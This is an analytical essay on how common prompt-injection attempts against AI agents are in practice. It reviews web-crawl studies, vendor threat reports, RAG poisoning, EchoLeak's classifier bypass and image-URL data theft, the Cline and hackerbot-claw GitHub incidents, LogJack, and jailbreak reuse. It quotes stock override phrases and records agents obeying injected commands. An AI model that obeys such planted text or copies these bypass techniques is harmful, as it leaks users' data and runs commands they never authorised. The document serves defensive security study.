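About half of the instances (7,887) are in HTTP headers, lines of information that a server sends ahead of the page and that browsers don't display. About 96% of these use one of two invented field names, X-AI or X-LLM, and a few name a vendor, as in X-ChatGPT. The X-LLM field appears 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts, which looks like a setting that many administrators copied or that some software adds by default.

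Many of the header instructions probably never reach a model, because an agent's software drops the headers if it extracts only the text of a page.

Other instructions were in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code, or in the structured data that sites provide for search engines. Some were in the metadata that messaging apps use to build link previews, so an AI system could read them without opening the page. Together with the headers, these places account for 70% of the instances, and browsers don't show any of them to visitors.

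The remaining 4,608 instances were in ordinary page elements. In January 2026 the team opened those pages in an automated browser and found 2,703 instances that a visitor couldn't see and 236 that a visitor could. Most of the rest had disappeared. The hidden text was usually almost the same colour as the background, behind another element or outside the visible window. Including the 70% of instances that browsers never display, the team concludes that about 87% of all instances are invisible.

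That figure probably overstates how many authors were trying to hide something. The team counts text as invisible if its contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, but people often read pale grey text below that limit. The rule about the visible window may also count text that a visitor could reach by scrolling. And someone who puts a message for software into an HTTP header is using the header for its normal purpose, not hiding the message.

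The team looked for earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to find out how long the instructions had been up. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. So about two thirds date from October 2024 or before, when few people had an agent that could buy things for them. Most of the people who wrote these injections were probably thinking about crawlers and chatbots.

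This method finds only injections that were still online in October 2025. It misses an instruction posted in March and deleted in May, for example, so a typical injection may last a much shorter time than these figures suggest. The January check supports this, since about a third of the instances in ordinary page elements had gone, for reasons such as a job listing closing or somebody changing a form. Some sites may also have shown the automated browser a different page, although the team reloaded pages in a normal browser to check.

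### Google's scan

Google also searched Common Crawl, which publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless and came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results.

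Many of the genuine cases were pranks. One site owner used invisible text to make visiting assistants change their tone, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives "Tweet like a bird" as an example. Other site owners wanted to help, such as by getting AI summaries to include relevant context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, and at least one used a long prompt that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

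Google treats attempts to keep AI agents away as a separate group. Most were simple requests not to crawl the site. A more hostile one directed agents to a second page that streams text forever, presumably to waste their operators' resources.

Google classes data theft and destruction as "malicious." It found a small number of theft attempts. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes one whose author asked the AI to email the computer's password file and the contents of a folder that normally holds login keys. Google thought the author was experimenting. The destructive attempts included commands to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods security researchers published in 2025.

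Google repeated the scan on several snapshots of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no counts, so this could mean an increase from 25 cases to 33. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If the later one had about a third more pages, that alone could explain the increase.

Google still expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because a hijacked agent can now do more and attackers can use AI to lower their costs. The prediction is reasonable, but the 32% figure adds little support for it.

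### Unit 42 and the ad with 24 injections

Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) that attackers are now actively using indirect injection. Its evidence comes from telemetry, the records a company collects from its products while customers use them.

The main evidence is a scam advertisement that the team first reported in December 2025. The page sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Advertising platforms increasingly use AI to check ads before they run, and somebody had hidden 24 copies of an instruction to approve the ad in the page, each disguised differently. Some copies were too small to see or sat far outside the window. Others were encoded in ways a model might decode, written in several languages, or split into pieces that make sense only when read together. One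 script waited before adding its text to the page, apparently to get past scanners that check a page only once.

The page's author labelled the disguises in the code as numbered layers, which suggests they were working through a list of known tricks. The page is also an outlier, since only 26 of the 11,722 pages in the combined data from Khodayari and colleagues contain more than ten instances.

This is the most convincing case of a serious attack in any of these reports, because the attacker had an obvious financial motive and put in real effort. Injections are rare on the web, but that doesn't protect an ad reviewer, because it has to read whatever pages advertisers submit. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working ad-checking system.

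Unit 42 describes twelve more detections. In one, a site imitating a known betting brand presents itself as the only official source. The owner of another site tries to make agents buy running shoes, and a spa asks agents only to praise it. Two related sites contain an instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

Unit 42 rates each case by what would happen if an AI system obeyed, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. Nonsense output and ordinary anti-scraping messages are low severity. Biased hiring decisions and reviews are medium. Scams and unauthorised payments are high, and destroyed data, crashed systems and leaked information are critical.

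On this scale, a short hidden line on a small website telling AI agents to delete their database is rated critical, while the ad scam, with its 24 disguises, is rated only high. The scale helps decide what an agent must never be able to do, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the author of an attempt is.

The published examples are also more severe than the telemetry as a whole, with eight of the twelve at high or critical severity. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common intent was irrelevant output, which is low severity, at 28.6%. Data destruction followed at 14.2%, and attempts to get past content moderation at 9.5%. Unit 42 doesn't give the sample size, so 9.5% could mean 2 cases out of 21 or 200 out of 2,100.

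Unit 42's breakdown of hiding methods seems to contradict the crawl study. Visible text was the largest group, at 37.8%, ahead of text inside HTML attributes and text hidden by the page's styling. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions. Unit 42 counts text in a page's footer as visible, while Khodayari and colleagues may count it as hidden if a visitor has to scroll down to it. Unit 42's list also omits HTTP headers, which account for about half of the crawl study's instances.

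Unit 42 and the crawl study agree fairly well on how often an affected page contains only one injection. Unit 42 found this on 75.8% of affected pages, and the crawl study found it on 83%.

### Forcepoint's ten payloads

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten cases from its search of live websites. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani explains that the company's systems flagged pages containing four stock phrases, including "If you are an LLM". He interprets nearly all ten cases as attacks, but several of his interpretations are doubtful.

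In the first case, someone hid a comment asking AI assistants for a secret API key, the password a program uses to access a service. Sewani classifies this as credential theft. But the comment's writer also told the AI not to analyse the code or reveal "the flag", which in hacking competitions is the piece of text players have to find. The writer was probably trying to stop contestants from using an AI to solve the puzzle.

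Sewani calls another case the most technically sophisticated of the ten. It combines a fake system-prompt tag with an imitation of an internal control code from the AI company Anthropic, to make the model refuse to answer. The comment around it is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani thinks is meant to look like a developer's note if anyone inspects the page. It could also be a real developer's note about a joke.

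In a third case, which seems unrelated to organised crime, a blogger uses a hidden footer to ask AI systems to credit him by name, mention his consulting work and say "cows" repeatedly.

Other cases are more worrying. One page contains a payment link in metadata that imitates a standard format, so that an agent might treat a donation as the page's normal action. Unit 42's collection includes a very similar trick. Another page has a command to delete a folder that Sewani thinks is a backup.

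Sewani also includes one of the two sites that asked for $5,000. He argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show an attack ready for immediate use. Unit 42 lists the PayPal account, whose name matches the other site's domain. A thief who wanted to stay anonymous would be unlikely to choose that name, so the page may well be somebody's experiment. Either way, the two companies' collections overlap, so adding them together would count some pages twice.

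Forcepoint later described the ten payloads as "working attacks". Sewani doesn't report testing any of them on an AI system.

### Pranks, weapons or toolkits

The three companies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Google sees mostly pranks and experiments but expects worse. Unit 42's report opens by saying attackers have weaponised the method but ends by saying they are experimenting with it. Help Net Security compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Some press coverage went much further. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", although Google had reported only attempts.

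Google's judgement that injection authors are unsophisticated depends partly on its search method, because searching for stock phrases mostly finds people who use them. The email about restructuring materials that OpenAI described was written to look like ordinary office correspondence, and Google's scan would probably miss a similar text on a web page. The crawl study has the same weakness. Its team reports that 99% of the injections directly override the model's task, but many of its search phrases presumably match that kind of injection.

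Unit 42's claim about weaponisation is based mostly on what the prompt writers asked AI systems to do. The ad scam supports the claim well, but a line telling AI systems to delete their database supports it only if its writer had some reason to think a system able to do that would read and obey it.

Sewani infers "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation" from several domains sharing the same wording, but doesn't say how many. People often share a joke or an anti-scraping message without coordinating. Khodayari and colleagues also found that a few dozen wordings account for nearly all of their instances, yet they saw no evidence of coordination.

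The evidence of organised tools is better for marketers than for criminals. The long promotional prompt that Google found seemed to come from marketing software, and Microsoft traced the one-click summary buttons it found to free ready-made code. To show that criminals have something similar, a researcher would need to link the sites by more than their wording, such as by a shared payment account or server. The PayPal account is the clearest such link in the reports, and it connects only two sites.

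Google's description seems closest to the truth for the public web as a whole, though the ad scam is an exception. I expect there are other exceptions that these searches miss, such as injections on short-lived domains and on pages that show them only to AI agents.

### When a site defends itself

Much of the disagreement is over how to classify a site owner's attempt to keep AI out. One of Sewani's ten cases is a hidden notice on a personal website telling AI systems that the copyright owner has forbidden them to answer questions about the page and that they should write a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls this a denial-of-service attack. It would probably count as data protection under the crawl study's categories and as deterrence under Google's.

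The same thing happens with other kinds of instruction. The table shows where each would most likely fall.

| Instruction | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 | Sewani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to discuss this page | Defensive | Deterrence | Low or medium | Denial of service |
| Produce nonsense | Offensive | Prank | Low | Poisoned output |
| Recommend this site | Offensive | Search optimisation | Medium, or high for a scam | Hijacked output or traffic |
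| Delete files | Offensive | Malicious | Critical | Data destruction |

The argument for counting defences as attacks is that they work the same way. The site owner tries to make a model disobey the person using it, and a model that obeys a polite refusal notice might also obey a thief. The person affected may have done nothing wrong. A reader who asks an assistant to summarise one article isn't scraping the site, but could still get an unrelated poem instead of a summary.

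But site owners have a legitimate interest in how companies use their work, and few good ways to enforce it. They can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should avoid, but compliance is voluntary. Khodayari and colleagues argue that the web needs a machine-readable, enforceable way for owners to state such preferences without resorting to injection. Instructions to AI systems on web pages are also not always attacks. Unit 42's own article opens with a "Directive for AI agents", which tells them not to follow the commands it quotes.

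All of these texts count as attempts, whatever the author's motive. Whether an attempt is also an attack should depend on what happens to the user if the agent obeys. Obeying a request not to train on a page does the user no harm, and refusing to summarise a page does very little. A command to delete files is an attack even if the author only meant to punish scrapers.

The share of attacks in the crawl study depends heavily on what counts as an attack. If only promotion, data theft and destructive commands count, attacks make up at most 11% of the study's 15,387 instances, and data theft and destructive commands alone make up about 1%. If every attempt at disruption counts too, the share could be as high as 68%. Most of the difference comes from requests for garbage output, which can ruin a summary but don't give whoever wrote them any money or data.

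## The case that attempts come from retrieved documents, email and code repositories

Email and code repositories suit an attacker with a particular target. Someone who emails an employee of a company with an AI assistant, or files a bug report in a software project where an AI agent sorts the reports, knows roughly which system will read the text and what it can reach. An attacker who hides an instruction on a web page instead has to wait for an unknown agent to visit.

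Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection through retrieved documents, email and code repositories works on real products. Well-documented attempts by outsiders are much rarer, and most of them happened in public code repositories, where anyone can inspect the records.

### From a document to a tool call

Retrieval-augmented generation starts before any customer writes in. The shop's software splits its help pages, old tickets and product reviews into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, separate from the model that answers customers, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages about similar subjects get similar vectors.

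When a customer asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The software compares the question's vector $q$ with each passage's vector $p$, often by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The software copies the $k$ highest-scoring passages, say five, into the model's input along with the question. The model then either answers or writes a tool call.

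The score measures whether a passage is about the right subject, but not who wrote it or whether it is true. Unless the shop adds its own check, the retrieval system ranks a stranger's review the same way it ranks the shop's refund policy.

### What a poisoned passage has to achieve

A poisoned passage has to rank high enough for the software to retrieve it, and the model then has to follow it. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 paper by Wei Zou and colleagues, sets out these two conditions for attacks that make a system give a wrong answer to a chosen question. A passage meant to trigger a tool call has to meet the same conditions.

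Whether a passage ranks high enough to be retrieved depends on the other passages about the same subject. If the shop has a dozen clear help pages about late parcels, a poisoned review on that subject has to outrank most of them. But if nobody at the shop has written about returning a gift without a receipt, almost any passage about it will be retrieved.

The conditions also require different text, because the words that match a customer's question differ from those that give an order. Zou and colleagues therefore built each poisoned text from two parts, one to match the question and one to steer the answer.

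More recent work tries to make a single document match many questions, which Ravia (2025) calls "RAG spraying" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An email with one vector is retrieved only for questions close to that vector. An attacker can get around this by sending many emails, or one long email that the software splits into many passages.

Ravia's team at Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, also tried to scatter copies of the same text by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols and adding random characters. They expected a language model to still understand the altered copies. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The test shows that the copies spread out, but it doesn't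 show that they are close to questions people ask.

Some attackers may not need access to the document store. Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that plants entries in an agent's long-term memory using only ordinary queries, with a reported injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures only whether an entry gets into memory. For the attack to work, the agent must later retrieve the entry and act differently because of it.

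The table below follows one poisoned passage through a day at a large shop. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Share that continues | Queries left |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask questions | | 10,000 |
| The software retrieves the poisoned passage | 30% | 3,000 |
| The model follows it | 2% | 60 |
| The software allows the tool call | 50% | 30 |

Each percentage applies only to the queries that are left after the step before, so the chance that any one query ends in a harmful action is

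$$0.30\times 0.02\times 0.50=0.003$$

or 3 in 1,000. A model that ignores the instruction 98% of the time sounds fairly safe, but the shop still pays out 30 bad refunds a day until somebody finds the passage.

Thirty percent is a lot for one passage. A review of a single product might come up for only 1% of questions, which would mean one bad refund a day, so an attacker has a reason to use spraying. How often the model follows the passage matters just as much. If it did so half the time, as ChatGPT did with the restructuring email that OpenAI described, the shop would pay out 750 bad refunds a day. The shop has most control over the last step, whether a refund call goes through. If staff had to approve nearly every refund, so that only one call in fifty went through, the 30 bad refunds a day would fall to about one.

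### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack on a retrieval system is EchoLeak, which Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching sources that include that person's mailbox, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them and so add text to a mailbox it searches.

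Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Their attack starts with one long email, with headings for complete guides to subjects such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, and the same instruction under each heading. The heading matches the user's question and the text below it contains the instruction, much as in the two-part texts that Zou and colleagues built. The researchers couldn't see how Copilot's search worked, so they couldn't tune the email to it. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no rate.

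The instruction told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address. Microsoft's classifiers were supposed to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but the researchers got past them by wording the instruction as if it were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. To get the information out, the researchers used that format to make Copilot display an image whose address contained the stolen text. A browser loads images automatically and sends the full address when it does. Microsoft allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through one of them, a Microsoft Teams server that would fetch outside content. They also instructed Copilot never to refer to the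 email, which kept the email out of the sources it showed the user.

The information leaked through an image in Copilot's answer, so restricting which tools Copilot could call would not have stopped it. The last step in the shop's table should therefore cover everything the software does with the model's output, including how it displays an answer.

Press reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim never has to open the email, though the victim does have to use Copilot. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background and acting on the hidden instructions, but SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack that starts when the victim asks about a subject the email mentions. SecurityWeek's version fits much better with Ravia's account of how retrieval works. If it is right, an email about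 leave policies does nothing until the recipient asks Copilot about that or a closely related subject.

No one has publicly reported an attack on a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that it had addressed the problem before it affected customers. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and marked it as not exploited. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, also knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted customers.

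These statements rest mostly on Microsoft's own account. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, cites Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. Microsoft is in a far better position than Aim to search for earlier attacks, but it didn't say in its statement how it checked. The weakness also stayed open for months after Aim reported it in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and the two companies disclosed the weakness in June. A victim would have had trouble noticing an attack because Copilot hid the email. Still, nobody has identified a victim, so EchoLeak belongs with the demonstrations.

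The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in its subtitle. The product was real and widely used, but the only people known to have carried out the attack are the researchers who reported it.

The discoverers have also given conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim's question-and-answer page says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked, a company could have closed the channel, though its staff would have lost Copilot's help with external email.

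Microsoft has since disclosed more Copilot flaws that could leak information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one with the same severity score as EchoLeak, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a less severe one that requires some action by the user. Microsoft marked both as not exploited. The listings are good evidence that researchers keep finding flaws in Copilot, but they contain no sign that attackers are using them.

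### Other demonstrations

Vissers lists as "real-world incidents" two earlier cases in which attackers hid instructions in shared files. One used a Google Doc to target Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the other used a SharePoint file to target Copilot. The footnotes cite write-ups by security researchers who had found the weaknesses, so these too are demonstrations. The restructuring email also came from researchers.

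Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on coding agents. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, summarises a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A Microsoft post (2026) describes another against a version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub, the code-hosting site.

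| Channel | Who could write to it | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Doc | Anyone who could share a file with the victim | Bard leaked sensitive information |
| SharePoint file | Anyone who could share a file with the victim | Copilot made harmful calls to other software |
| Code repository | Anyone who could get a developer to open it in Claude Code | Claude Code ran commands that gave outsiders remote access to the developer's machine |
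| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | Any GitHub user, if the project is public | Claude Code's file-reading tool could expose the project's secret keys |

Anthropic fixed the file-reading weakness by blocking access to the files involved. The repository demonstration is the closest of these to an attack through package documentation, because developers routinely ask an agent to get somebody else's code running.

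Cloud logs, the records that programs write as they run, are a less obvious channel. When a customer's input makes a shop's program fail, the error message often includes that input. A customer can therefore put text in the shop's logs by causing an error, even without an account on the shop's systems. If the shop has a debugging agent that reads the logs and repairs faults, the customer's text reaches an agent that may be allowed to run commands.

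*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports a test that used 32 malicious log entries and ten harmless ones, written to look like real records from Amazon's cloud service. Many of the malicious entries imitate advice that an engineer might find in a log. They describe a fault, cite an invented company procedure and give a command as the approved remedy. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.

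When the prompt allowed fixes, the eight models issued the exact injected command in 0% to 86.2% of trials. Of the three filters that Shah could test on the 32 log entries, two caught one entry each and the third caught none. All three flagged the same text outside a log, so they apparently missed the attacks because a timestamp and a service name made them look like routine operations.

When the prompt allowed fixes, one model issued dangerous commands in 44% of its trials on harmless entries. Some of these entries were reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, and they included the repair steps. An investigator who finds that a debugging agent ran a damaging command therefore can't assume that somebody planted the command.

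LogJack is a fairly artificial demonstration. Shah wrote the log entries by hand, gave the agent tools that would accept any command, and didn't test any debugging agent that a company uses. The experiment is a good reason to require approval before such an agent changes anything, but it doesn't show that anyone has attacked one through its logs.

### Attacks on code repositories

Outsiders have clearly tried prompt injection on GitHub. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is usually a bug report or a request, or a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Some projects now have an AI agent read each new issue or pull request automatically. In these cases, the software puts the new text straight into the agent's input, so the agent always receives it and an attacker doesn't have to make it outrank other documents in a search.

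Microsoft says it began its research after seeing prompt-injection attempts in public repositories. The most serious known case involves Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of installs.

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up a Claude-based agent to answer new GitHub issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The software copied the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

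The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files for later jobs to reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. Anyone who got the agent to run a command could push out the genuine cached files and put altered ones in their place. The release job would then load the altered files while holding the keys needed to publish software under Cline's name.

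The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that he got no useful reply and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within about 30 minutes, but while replacing its keys it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the still-active key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

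The altered version installed OpenClaw, the personal AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no other changes, so the harm was small, but whoever held the key could have published anything. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* says the release reached roughly 4,000 developer systems, though Cline's account gives no number.

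The Next Web also states as fact that an injected issue title let the attackers steal the key, but the people closest to the case do not. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do through the issue title and doesn't say this route was proved. Khan writes that it is unclear whether the attackers got in through the issue-sorting agent, though he considers it the most obvious path.

The circumstantial evidence is strong. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline that draws on an archive of public GitHub activity, shows that an account called "glthub-actions" had opened an issue containing a prompt injection by 28 January. The account closed the issue, retitled it "user error" and opened and closed more test issues over the next few days. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release job failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as typical of a poisoned cache.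 On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold working keys.

Khan says he didn't cause those failures. The AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository. In that copy, the agent ran his injected command on every attempt. The evidence is that an outsider attempted an injection, the agent obeyed a similar one in tests, signs of tampering appeared within days, and somebody later used a stolen key. The injection probably worked, but that isn't proven. A log of the agent running the attacker's command in Cline's own repository would settle the matter, but neither Cline nor Khan has published one.

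A few days after the altered release, another attacker began attacking public repositories. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account that called itself an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The account targeted at least seven projects between 21 February and 2 March. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection for the kind of automated jobs the account attacked.

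One target was ambient-code/platform, a project where Claude reviewed pull requests. The attacker opened a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. The new version contained instructions for Claude to add a line to another file, save the change to the project and post a fake approval. The project's software loaded the attacker's file as trusted instructions rather than as data.

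Claude refused and posted a warning. The attacker rewrote the instructions as ordinary review guidelines and tried again, and Claude refused those too. Claude probably couldn't have obeyed anyway. The workflow's GitHub token had permission to change the code, but the project had restricted Claude to viewing pull requests and issues and posting comments.

Datadog Security Labs reports that the same account tried prompt injection on Datadog, a monitoring company, through GitHub issues. According to a summary of Datadog's report on sysdesign-wiki, the attacker wanted Claude to relabel all the project's issues. Claude refused twice, and no secrets would have been at risk if it had complied.

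The Next Web suggests that such attacks succeed or fail because the model's defences are inconsistent. That may be true, but the Cline and ambient-code cases are hard to compare because they involved different models and different requests. Khan's test used Claude Opus 4.5, and the ambient-code reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Khan's title imitated a tool error and asked the agent to install a missing helper program, which is a normal request for a coding agent. The ambient-code attacker asked a reviewer to approve its own vandalism.

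Nearly all the damage the account did came from ordinary software flaws. Some projects ran code from a stranger's pull request with their own permissions, and others passed a branch name or file name to the shell in a way that let it run as a command. These flaws let the attacker run code directly, without needing prompt injection. The attacker used flaws like these to steal a token from a popular list of Go software and to take over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where it deleted years of releases. Sharma says in one place that the attacker ran code in at least four of the seven projects and in another that it was at least six, but neither count includes the injection at ambient-code.

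The attacker may also have targeted developers' own machines. Hackread's *AI Bot Hackerbot-Claw Targets Microsoft, DataDog and CNCF GitHub Repos* reports a finding by the security company Pillar Security that the campaign used a 2,000-word prompt to try to make developers' local AI assistants collect cloud passwords and security keys. If any assistant followed the prompt, that would be far more serious than a defaced file.

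Shah describes an older attack on Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Somebody used a software update to plant a prompt in an extension for a popular code editor, with instructions for the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. The public can't normally write to a product's extension, so the attacker first had to compromise the supply chain that produced it. Shah doesn't report that any assistant carried out the instructions.

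The repository cases therefore include one likely success, several failed attempts and a few with unclear outcomes. They are probably overrepresented, for much the same reason that résumés and web pages are. GitHub keeps a public record of issues and pull requests, which let outsiders reconstruct the Cline incident a month later.

### Private document stores

There is very little public evidence of real poisoning inside private document stores. EchoLeak and the two shared-file cases show that it can work, but researchers carried out all three. None of the accounts above includes a confirmed case of an agent acting on an instruction that an outsider planted in a company's internal files or mailboxes.

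The same is true of support tickets, package documentation and tool descriptions. A tool's publisher writes its description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. Chu lists hidden instructions in tool descriptions as one of three "production incidents", but describes all three as things attackers can do and names no victim.

Such attacks may still have happened. Nobody outside a company can search its files the way Khodayari and colleagues searched the web, and a company that finds a poisoned document has little reason to announce it. A company might also fail to find one, since a search for the usual phrases would have missed the EchoLeak email. Ravia also says that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce, which makes it hard to train a classifier that does better than a phrase search.

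An outsider also needs some way to write to the document store. That is difficult if only the legal department can edit it, as with a folder of policies, but easy if the store automatically takes in emails, tickets, reviews or files from business partners, even if only employees can search it. Customers write the reviews and tickets in the shop's collection, so it is an easy target.

Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is the closest thing to a check across many private data stores. It covers one flaw in one product, and Microsoft hasn't published the evidence behind it.

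## The case that most attempts reuse public jailbreaks

Someone who wants to trick a shop's refund assistant can copy a jailbreak in seconds, because people have posted them online since shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If most attackers do this, most attempts should repeat wording that others have published, whether they arrive in a chat message, a résumé, a web page or a bug report.

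Public jailbreak collections are large, and researchers saw players in one attack game adopt each other's tricks. It is much harder to show that most attempts against deployed agents are copies. Web scans find the same few wordings over and over, but one person with a large website can produce a thousand copies alone.

### Where people make and share jailbreaks

The best-known early jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", in which the user asks ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. *Do anything now*, a 2024 study by Shen, Chen and colleagues, identified 1,405 jailbreaks among prompts from Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023.

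The team grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families of jailbreaks. Twenty-eight user accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Over the year, posting shifted from forums to prompt-sharing sites. Five of the prompts got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer forbidden questions about 95% of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

These numbers cover only what people posted. A prompt that stayed online for 240 days may have had thousands of users or very few. It may also be useless against a support bot, because its author wrote it to get forbidden answers from ChatGPT, not to bypass refund limits.

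Criminals discuss jailbreaks too. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Jailbreaking was the most discussed AI topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly 75%. But the more skilled members were moving to models they could download and run themselves, and some removed the safety training from these models. Attackers don't need jailbreaks when they use such a model for their own work, but it doesn't help them against somebody else's agent, because the victim chooses that agent's model.

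Attack games add to the public supply of attack prompts. Bordair, a small company that sells software for detecting prompt injections, has published more than 62,000 labelled attack samples on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It also runs a game called Castle and says most players arrive without knowing what prompt injection means. *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, gives figures of over a million players and 80 million prompts for Lakera's Gandalf games. Researchers released 279,000 of those prompts in 2025.

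### Copying in Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which copying could be traced. Each player has a bank account guarded by two pieces of text they write, one placed before whatever a visitor types and one after. Together, these instruct a language model to say "access granted" only if the visitor enters a secret code. An attacker picks an account without seeing its defence, types something and reads the model's reply. The attacker takes a share of the money if the reply is "access granted"; otherwise, the defender earns a little.

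Players made 563,349 attacks, of which 294,680 were distinct, so about 48% repeated an earlier text. Because one player can try a good attack on a hundred accounts, this figure doesn't measure how often players copied each other.

The week-to-week changes in strategy are better evidence. The team sorted 3,912 successful attacks into 16 strategies using a topic model, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together, and tracked the main strategies over nine weeks. At first, most players asked or ordered the model to grant access. Later, many adopted a role-play in which the model is a sentient door with a new access code. By the end, they had switched to inserting a rare string that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't repeat, which often made it disregard the defender's instructions.

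Toyer and colleagues also know how tricks spread inside the game, because players could see attacks on their own accounts and borrowed the best parts. Two popular tricks came from outside the game. A writer named Fell had listed the rare string in 2023 as one of several that the model handled strangely, and somebody else had shown on Twitter that long runs of one character made the model produce random web text. As far as Toyer and colleagues know, nobody had found repeated characters useful for prompt injection before the game.

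So the players took an idea from a public post and put it to a new use. A search for sentences copied from jailbreak sites would have missed this kind of reuse.

Attackers outside the game learn from each other less easily. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page rarely sees a reply, and a shop's customers can't read each other's chats. Wording from the game can still work elsewhere. Toyer and colleagues tried several of the game's strategies on real applications and found that these made attacks easier to build, even though the applications worked quite differently from the game. But the game's models date from 2023.

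### The same few wordings on the web

For web pages, the main evidence of reuse is a template analysis by Khodayari and colleagues, who counted the different wordings among the 15,387 instances in their combined data.

They first normalised each text by decoding its HTML, putting it in lower case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and replacing numbers and random-looking strings with placeholders. They then reduced it to an unordered set of meaningful words. They assigned two texts to the same template if their word sets overlapped by more than 0.75.

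One common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two sets share by the number of words that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

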